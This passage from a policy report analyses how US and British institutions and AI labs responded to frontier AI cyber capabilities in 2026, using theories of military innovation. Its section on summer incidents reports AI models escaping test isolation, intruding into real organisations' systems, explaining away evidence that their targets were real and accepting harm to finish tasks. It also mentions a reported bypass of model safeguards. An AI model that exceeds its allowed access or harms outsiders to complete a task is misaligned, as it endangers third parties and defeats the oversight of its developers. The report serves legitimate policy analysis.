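A report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, led the government to intervene. The theory's categories fit Amazon's role badly, because Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, sold access to its models and partnered with it in Project Glasswing, while also developing competing models.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research, all in return for a closer relationship.

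This was an extremely fast civilian intervention, but it is less clear that it made anyone safer. Anthropic found that several older models, including one of its smallest, could produce everything that had alarmed the government. The company had an interest in that finding, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were very strong both before and after the change. The new safeguard also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

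The order most clearly harmed defenders. Trusted partners were using Mythos 5, the version reserved for them, to find and fix flaws, and they lost access for at least two weeks. This is a clear example of Johansen and Kruck's trade-off, since the state gained control over a model by stopping the people who were using it on the state's behalf. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on the safeguards.

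### Licensing without a licence

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Commentators with different politics called this licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had really set up an involuntary approval system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepted that no single step amounted to a licensing regime, but thought the steps together did. In its view, every lab had seen what happened to Anthropic and would now treat a request as an order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also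 used the language of approval. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

The strongest reply is Just Security's legal argument, which pointed out that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute and that courts would quickly stop one that lacked it. But courts can only stop a system if somebody challenges it, and a company that wants its product back on sale within days has good reason to negotiate instead. Anthropic complied on the evening the letter arrived, even though it disagreed.

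"Licensing" may be too generous a term for this arrangement. A licence has published conditions, and an applicant who meets them can expect to receive it. Johansen and Kruck likewise define hard regulation by precise and binding obligations. In June the government had the power to stop a release but had published no standard for using it. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The arrangement doesn't fit any of the theory's four forms of control, because the government acted as a superior without issuing rules or having the expertise to do the work itself.

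Secrecy and improvisation could also make the government less well informed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that an executive whose company discovers a dangerous ability in its product may hesitate to tell an administration that might ban it. In April, Anthropic briefed officials before it announced Mythos Preview. If labs stop giving such briefings, the government will recognise the next threat later, and the delay will appear to be the agencies' fault.

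Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and grounded in technical facts. It also began drafting a common scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June case would have scored low on that scale. An agreed scale would not have prevented the government from acting, but officials could have consulted it on a Friday afternoon in addition to the company's word and Amazon's report.

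### The incidents of the summer

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Executives elsewhere in the industry pressed for more detail, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later set out plans to harden its research systems, monitor models' written reasoning more closely, improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and centralise its incident response.

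Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake by Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

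OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for incidents of its own. This resembles the reactive innovation that Kimberly Zisk found among Soviet officers, except that Anthropic was reacting to a rival's accident and not to its doctrine. It is a good example of rivals learning from each other, but it is also a little worrying, because the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and nobody at Anthropic had noticed it before the search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the incidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

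The company's explanation changed over the following weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. On 9 September Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also said that its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong.

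Theorists of military innovation would recognise the first explanation, because organisations tend to favour the diagnosis that demands less of them. An operational failure calls for a better test environment, whereas an alignment failure casts doubt on how the company trains its models, which is its main business. To its credit, Anthropic corrected itself publicly within six weeks and gave METR wide access to its records and staff, while armies have often needed a war to do as much.

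By 31 August Anthropic had moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger isolation and introduced software that stops a test if a model tries to leave its environment. Outside testers now had to state in writing which systems a model may touch, and to confirm that the task can be solved, since models facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way round it. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and a few parts remained paused. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring of tests had been too limited.

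All these measures make the existing work safer without changing what the work is. The same post went further, saying that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow development together, and calling for one as soon as possible. Such a slowdown would be an innovation by Rosen's definition, because the labs would have to give up part of the competition that defines them. It would also require an industry-wide agreement.

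### The cryptography statement

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed with the government about their ongoing research into weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The companies had told officials about weaknesses they had found. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026).

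On 5 December the companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Nobody has published the date of the discovery, so the lag between it and the labs' response is unknown. This episode shows the trade-off between competence and control more sharply than the June one, because here the government wanted to control the research itself, not just a product. The NSA has good reasons to keep such findings secret, but it also breaks codes, and an outsider cannot tell whether it wanted time to protect American systems or to exploit foreign ones. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing,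 we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

In 2022 the US government set a target of 2035 for moving its systems to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. If any of the new weaknesses requires another replacement of that size, a few months' pause would matter much less than how soon the people designing the replacement can see the problem.

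Harvey Sapolsky would probably have noticed that the two competing labs answered together. Their joint statement may have protected them as "jointness" protects the armed services, because neither had to fear that the other would win favour by accepting the NSA's terms.

### Fast, but by whose clock

| Trigger | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers object to Fable 5's hidden switch, from 9 June | Anthropic makes it visible, 11 June | 2 days |
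| Commerce Department's directive, 12 June | Anthropic shuts down both models | Hours |
| The same directive | New safeguard in place and Fable 5 back on sale, 1 July | 19 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Anthropic halts its cyber tests, 23 July | 2 days |
| Earliest of the three incidents in the July report, April | Anthropic discovers it, 24 July | About 3 months |
| Fourth incident, January | Anthropic discovers it, August | About 7 months |

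On one reading, the labs adapted much faster than the agencies. Anthropic restricted a model within weeks of seeing what it could do and moved 150 engineers without needing legislation. CISA's advisory on AI-driven attack tools came 181 days after the president's order. The comparison somewhat favours the labs, since a company can switch off its own product in an evening, while CISA has to persuade thousands of organisations it does not command. Still, it's hard to imagine a federal agency stopping most of its ordinary work to repair its defences, as Anthropic's product teams did in the spring.

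On the other reading, the labs responded quickly to a threat they had helped to create, at a time they had chosen. Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview's abilities before anyone else and decided when to disclose them. Critics who measure government delays in 2026 from 7 April are therefore counting from a date that a company picked. The nearest military parallel may be HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. The Royal Navy isn't praised for reacting promptly to the *Dreadnought*, because it introduced the ship itself.

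Defenders of the labs can answer that the technology was coming anyway. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's test network, so holding back Anthropic's model would have delayed the capability by about a month. The British admirals made a similar argument about foreign battleships. This is a good defence of any single lab, but it doesn't excuse the labs as a group, because each can point to the others. That is presumably why Anthropic now wants a joint mechanism for slowing down, and why, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins note, the labs admit that none of them can create one alone.

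Both readings are partly right, and the table suggests where each applies. The labs reacted within days when a customer complained, an official gave an order or a competitor made an embarrassing disclosure, but they took months to notice harm to outsiders who did not complain. Armies miss problems in a similar way because they lack an enemy, whereas labs miss them because the people they harm are often not their customers.

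Some evidence suggests that the restricted release gave defenders useful time. According to the NCSC, the autumn's AI-assisted attacks exploited no new weaknesses. This could be because attackers lacked access to the most capable models, or because the old weaknesses still worked well enough that they didn't need better models. A lab could make its own role in this easier to judge by publishing the date its staff first saw a dangerous ability in a model, as well as the date it told the public.

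## The explanations compared, with Britain as a second case

All four explanations predict that large security organisations will often be slow, so a slow response does not favour any one of them. They differ about what ends the delay. Posen's theory predicts that an agency will keep its old methods until the body it answers to orders a change the agency did not want. Sapolsky's predicts that an agency will change without an order once another body makes a serious claim on its mission. Rosen's predicts that units which promote specialists will change first, and will keep changing after politicians lose interest. Horowitz's predicts that two agencies under the same order will move at different speeds if one has more spare staff and flexible money, and that some agencies that want to change will fail.

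### One test for five episodes

The table applies these predictions to five episodes. "Fit" means that events matched the explanation's prediction, "misfit" means that they did not, and "no evidence" means that the public record has too little information to tell.

| Episode | Civilian intervention | Rivalry | Insiders | Adoption capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Fit: it opened 42 days after the president's order | Misfit: it opened without any visible contest to run it | No evidence: no known insider had promoted the idea | No evidence: it had no named operator whose staff anyone could count |
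| October task force | No evidence: no agency has yet had to change its methods | Weak fit: no rival plans, and so far no new method | No evidence: too early to see who takes up its plans | Misfit: a staff shortage does not explain CISA's absence |
| CISA staffing | Misfit: political leaders weakened the agency instead of pushing it to change | No evidence: no other agency visibly gained from the cuts | No evidence: little is public about tools that staff built | Fit: about a third of the staff left, and replacements waited for clearance |
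| Cyber Command's AI programme | Fit: Congress required an AI plan before the command set up its task force | No evidence: nothing links the programme to the campaign for a Cyber Force | Fit: there is no secure promotion pathway, and AI has mostly sped up existing missions | No evidence: the budget request jumped, but results are not public |
| Labs' release decisions | Misfit in April, when Anthropic acted before any order; fit in June, when it obeyed one | Misfit: rivalry gave labs reasons to relax safety promises | No evidence: outsiders do not know who argued for restricting the release | Fit: Anthropic could move staff to safeguards within weeks |

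Civilian intervention best explains the timing of American decisions, but timing is the easier of the theory's two predictions to meet. Posen also predicts that an order will overcome resistance, and nobody has reported that an agency resisted in any of these episodes. An agency that welcomed a new task would have behaved the same way.

Of the four explanations, adoption capacity has the most useful contrast to support it. Anthropic and CISA both had early warning of Claude Mythos Preview, but only Anthropic had staff to spare for a response. Anthropic also had the model and CISA did not, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of staffing. Still, the other three explanations give no reason to expect it.

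The insider explanation mostly can't be tested against these episodes, because they lasted months and careers take decades. Its blank entries are therefore no reason to reject it. The rivalry explanation does worse, because in the cases it doesn't fit, something new appeared without the contest that should have produced it.

The explanations may also work only in combination. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, the former US Navy secretary observed that old companies change or die, whereas nobody sets up ten navies and lets nine of them fail. He thought the best substitute for that pressure was an alliance of determined civilian leaders and officers who want change, because officers alone cannot move money between services. Like supporters of a Cyber Force, he thought the existing services give cyber work too little weight. His diagnosis combines elements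 of Posen, Sapolsky and Rosen, which a table scoring each explanation separately would not show.

### One principal or two

All five episodes are American, so they cannot show whether the American system of government itself causes delay. Deborah Avant set out to explain cases like Kennedy's failure to turn the US Army towards counterinsurgency. Her *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) compares the US Army in Vietnam with the British Army in the Boer War and in Malaya, where it fought a communist insurgency from 1948. The British Army adapted to these unfamiliar wars relatively easily, while the US Army was reluctant to adapt in Vietnam.

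Avant borrowed her explanation from new institutional economics, which studies how rules and incentives shape behaviour in organisations. She assumed that people at every level want more political power. Officers therefore pursue politicians' goals when they expect a reward, such as promotion or a larger budget. A British cabinet normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, so it controls budgets and senior appointments, and an army that ignores it has no other authority to appeal to. In the United States, the president and Congress each control part of the rewards. When they disagree, an officer who dislikes the president's plan can hope that Congress will protect the old one.

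Danzig described Congress as a brake or an accelerator rather than a steering wheel, because it cannot give a reform the sustained attention it needs. This fits Avant's theory well enough, since an agency reluctant to change only needs Congress to slow or stop the reform.

For 2026, the theory predicts that British agencies will respond faster than American ones and will pursue the same goals as their ministers. However, a single principal helps only while it is paying attention. British units in Afghanistan also served under a single principal, the cabinet, but the wider army learned little from their improvisation.

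### What the British institutions did

Britain had redirected its AI testers towards security more than a year before Mythos Preview. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would gain a team on criminal misuse. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that the institute dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech, a decision the fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised, and that by July it was recruiting experts on AI-enabled cybercrime.

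A British minister changed an institute's purpose with a speech, as we would expect from Avant's theory. But about four months later, the US commerce secretary renamed and redirected the equivalent American institute, also without a new law. The president and Congress did not need to agree, so the two systems moved at similar speeds.

By mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. It could also test leading models before their release. Its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister on AI, and its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. In December 2025 it published its first report on trends in frontier AI, based on two years of tests.

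The NCSC, which opened in 2016, kept its remit and issued repeated warnings. Its assessment of the threat up to 2027 had already cautioned that critical systems would become more exposed if their defences lagged. In April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, told the agency's annual conference that Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the government announced a £90 million package at the same event. Ministers had probably planned the package before Anthropic's announcement, which came only about two weeks before the conference.

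Guidance for businesses followed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of security updates while labs were still withholding their strongest models from the public. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint post with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect intruders and automate the response. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* summarises a letter that gave older advice, telling boards to follow the government's code on cyber governance and obtain its basic security certificate. Like CISA's November advisory, most of this guidance was adaptation at best.

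The government also tried the models on its own software. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine public bodies used frontier models to search published government code, with help from AISI and the NCSC. The organisers let each team choose its own method and build its own tools, and noted what worked. One team put every candidate flaw through six AI stages that challenged one another, then had a person check the result. Another ran ordinary scanning software first, then had the models investigate what it flagged.

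The teams reported 407 findings and fixed all the critical weaknesses. Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 a finding, not counting the time of the people who checked the findings. One weakness could have let an outsider run code on a machine that supported a government digital service by posting a specially written comment. The sessions resemble what Grissom called change from below, except that a central office started them and recorded the lessons. That office has planned a second phase with more departments and unpublished code.

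In July the NCSC announced plans for a larger programme, Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents. According to Futurescot, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would contain attacks and repair systems at machine speed. Some of the abilities the network needs still require research. In its annual report in November, the agency set out £60 million for a first phase, which will only detect and block attacks, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across the economy. Martin also notes Project DROMOS, a four-week pilot that expanded to live government networks and found hundreds of potential problems.

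Ministers made their main public decisions in October. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised to use frontier AI in the government's own defences and to create a specialist team for serious incidents involving AI agents. He told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The same day, the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and another department jointly published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

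A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, its main cyber legislation. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help officials learn how AI incidents happen and prevent similar ones, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. In the Budget of 28 October, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, called this a potentially landmark shift for a country that had relied on voluntary codes. However, the Treasury had not said which department would lead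 the work.

### Was Britain faster?

The table counts days from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Step | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision by political leaders | Day 56: executive order | Day 188: Narayan's statement |
| New national programme | Day 98: Gold Eagle opens | July: plan for Cyber Shield |
| New money | None in the order; a proposed cut to CISA | Day 210: £130 million for two programmes |
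| New legal powers over AI companies | None in the order | Day 195: amendment tabled, not yet law |

The president acted more than four months before British ministers did, so Avant's prediction fails if it is judged by the first row alone. But he could act quickly because he asked for nothing that needed Congress. The British decisions took longer but committed the government to more, which a cabinet with a majority can do.

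The bill counts against the theory because even a cabinet that controls the Commons has to wait for parliamentary time and get its bills through the Lords. The government announced the bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons was still considering Lords amendments on 24 November 2026. However, because the bill was already in progress, ministers were able to add AI to it within seven months, whereas a separate law would probably have taken years.

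Avant's theory explains cooperation better. It concerns how agencies respond to their principals, and the public record shows little conflict among Britain's principals. AISI and the NCSC worked together on guidance, tests and the government's pilot, and published the October measures with the Cabinet Office. In Washington, senators from both parties had to ask the president's task force to bring in CISA.

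### What else differs between the countries

Other differences could produce the same contrast. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so one organisation both gives public advice and has access to signals intelligence. The United States divides those functions between CISA and the NSA, which report through different departments. Britain's agencies may have cooperated because they had fewer rivals, regardless of how many principals they answered to.

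Britain and the United States also differ in capacity. In 2026, AISI had money and specialists, while CISA was rebuilding. Horowitz's theory would therefore predict a better British response even if both countries had the same constitution, so comparing only these two countries cannot separate his explanation from Avant's. A useful third case would be a cabinet system with a badly understaffed cyber agency.

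Britain also depends much more on foreign companies. RUSI, a London defence research institute, expects most British organisations to rely on tools from frontier AI firms in the short term, and asks how the government and critical infrastructure can avoid lasting dependence. The American directive of 12 June shows the danger, because its terms cut off foreign nationals, including British officials, from Anthropic's models. An American president can end British defenders' access to a model in an evening, and British ministers have no similar power over Anthropic. The new clause might help ministers inspect a foreign lab, but it would not guarantee that the lab keeps selling to them.

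### What the test cannot show

Five episodes and one comparison country are too few to rule out any of the explanations. The episodes are also not fully independent, because the same president ordered Gold Eagle and created the task force, so two of the five partly reflect one person's way of governing.

The theories also describe change over decades, while the record covers only months. The US Navy's use of aircraft in 1920 would have looked like a failure if judged after eight months. Promotions and new habits are harder to see than decisions over such a short period. This favours civilian intervention, which is about decisions, and puts Rosen's account at a disadvantage.

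Money from Congress, a determined insider and fear of a Cyber Force could all have pushed Cyber Command towards AI, and the visible programme would look the same whichever of them did. A better test would look for evidence of the steps in between, such as minutes that record who proposed the programme and who objected. Historians of the interwar navies have such papers, but nobody outside the government has them for 2026.

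Much of the response is also secret. Sullivan (2026) argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that classification keeps researchers from the data they need to judge how military AI performs. The Pentagon's own AI strategy has classified annexes. The NSA may have changed faster than any other agency without any public record of it, or it may have done very little.

Sullivan also disputes the premise that security institutions are slow. Under the Pentagon's strategy, which treats AI as a race, officials must review the resources of exercises that fail to use it meaningfully. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Sullivan thinks that armed forces can adopt AI quickly because taxpayers and civilians on the battlefield bear the consequences of mistakes. His examples mostly concern targeting and general tools, so the defence of civilian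 networks can still be slow even if armed forces adopt AI quickly for war.

Even the number of attacks is uncertain. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC rated 80 incidents nationally significant in the year to the end of August 2026. At the rate of four a week that Horne described in April, Britain would have passed 80 by late January. The two figures almost certainly count different things, and neither measures whether a faster response reduced the harm.

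The choice of episodes also biases the comparison. Gold Eagle, the task force and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models all made news, partly because politicians wanted attention for them or because something went wrong. An agency that quietly automated its patching in May would not appear in the table, so the comparison probably understates change from below and overstates the importance of presidents. Researchers could correct this by asking a random sample of agencies when each last changed how it handles a dangerous flaw.

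### Is the delay prudent?

Some of the delay that this report has so far treated as a fault may be good judgement. If AI will eventually favour defenders, a hurried reorganisation could waste money and break working defences to solve a temporary problem.

In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI favours defenders. He says serious attacks need creativity and deception, and AI is weak at both. Defence needs fast and accurate detection, which suits AI's strength in recognising patterns. Attackers who automate gain speed but become easier to notice. When OpenAI's escaped model broke into Hugging Face in July, it took 17,600 actions in four days, and the company's own AI agents detected it almost at once. The NCSC also expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because, as Martin reports its reasoning, they run the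 network, can install sensors in it and alter it, and decide what counts as normal behaviour on it.

Hugging Face is a favourable example, however, because the two organisations that Anthropic contacted after its own models broke into their systems had not noticed the intrusions. The advantage belongs to defenders who have already adopted AI. Maschmeyer accepts this, and expects a period in which attackers exploit organisations that are slow to adopt, especially small and medium-sized firms. He blames security management that rewards compliance with rules over practical protection. His long-run optimism does not justify waiting, because it depends on defenders adopting the tools.

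The argument against early reorganisation is separate and stronger. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, warned the Pentagon not to redesign its forces around AI yet. He argued that the Army's atomic divisions of the 1950s took nearly a decade to build and undo, and left the Army less ready for the wars it might actually have to fight. In the early 2000s, under its Future Combat Systems programme, the Army planned new formations around automated and unmanned vehicles. The technology did not mature, and the cancelled programme cost tens of billions of dollars. AI also fails in ways that matter in combat. In one test, marines hidden in a cardboard box got past an autonomous system's sensors. Plummer suspected that the Pentagon was slow mainly out of inertia, but thought this inertia might be keeping it from acting too soon on its enthusiasm for AI.

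British experience gives this some support in computer security. The NCSC told organisations to consider the legal, security and staffing risks before using AI to find software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The government's pilot found that AI agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them. An agency that bought the search tool before hiring people to check its results would overwhelm its staff. An automated defender with the power to shut down machines could cause damage like that of CrowdStrike's faulty update.

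Three differences weaken the analogy with the Army. Plummer wrote in December 2025, before the models that changed the threat existed, and his examples come from battlefields where data is scarce and enemies jam sensors. Unlike Taylor's army, network defenders can also test a new method before they depend on it.

The other reply is that the intrusions have started. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports Horne as saying that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that hostile states were probably behind about 75% of them. Most of these incidents were probably not AI-enabled, but they show that capable attackers are already inside or near the systems that a cautious government would defend later. Danzig adds that whoever uses AI first has a large but temporary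 advantage, because a defender who finds a flaw before the attackers do can close it for good.

Danzig also gives an example of how caution can go wrong. In the 1990s he wanted some American troops vaccinated against anthrax, but members of the military's Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine that would work against every biological threat. A Nobel laureate he consulted called such a vaccine a fantasy. An agency that waits for a fully reliable AI defender may be making the same mistake.

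The two sides are arguing about different changes. Plummer opposes new formations and doctrine, but he wants more field trials, better computer systems and independent attempts to break every AI tool before it enters combat. Danzig wants expertise and practice now. Neither gives a reason to leave a known flaw open. By the NCSC's count, 88% of the incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and attacks on systems exposed to the internet, and organisations can close those routes without a theory of AI warfare. The agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published by early December, argued that the models' progress had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

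Prudence and inertia can look identical from outside, but prudent officials can say what they are waiting for and what they are doing in the meantime. Cyber Command partly meets this test, since it ruled out fully autonomous tools while it tried different levels of human oversight. The British pilot meets it more clearly, because it took a month, cost little and revealed the shortage of human checkers before anyone built a larger system. CISA's queue of recruits waiting for clearance does not meet it on the public record, which contains no evidence that anyone used the wait to learn.
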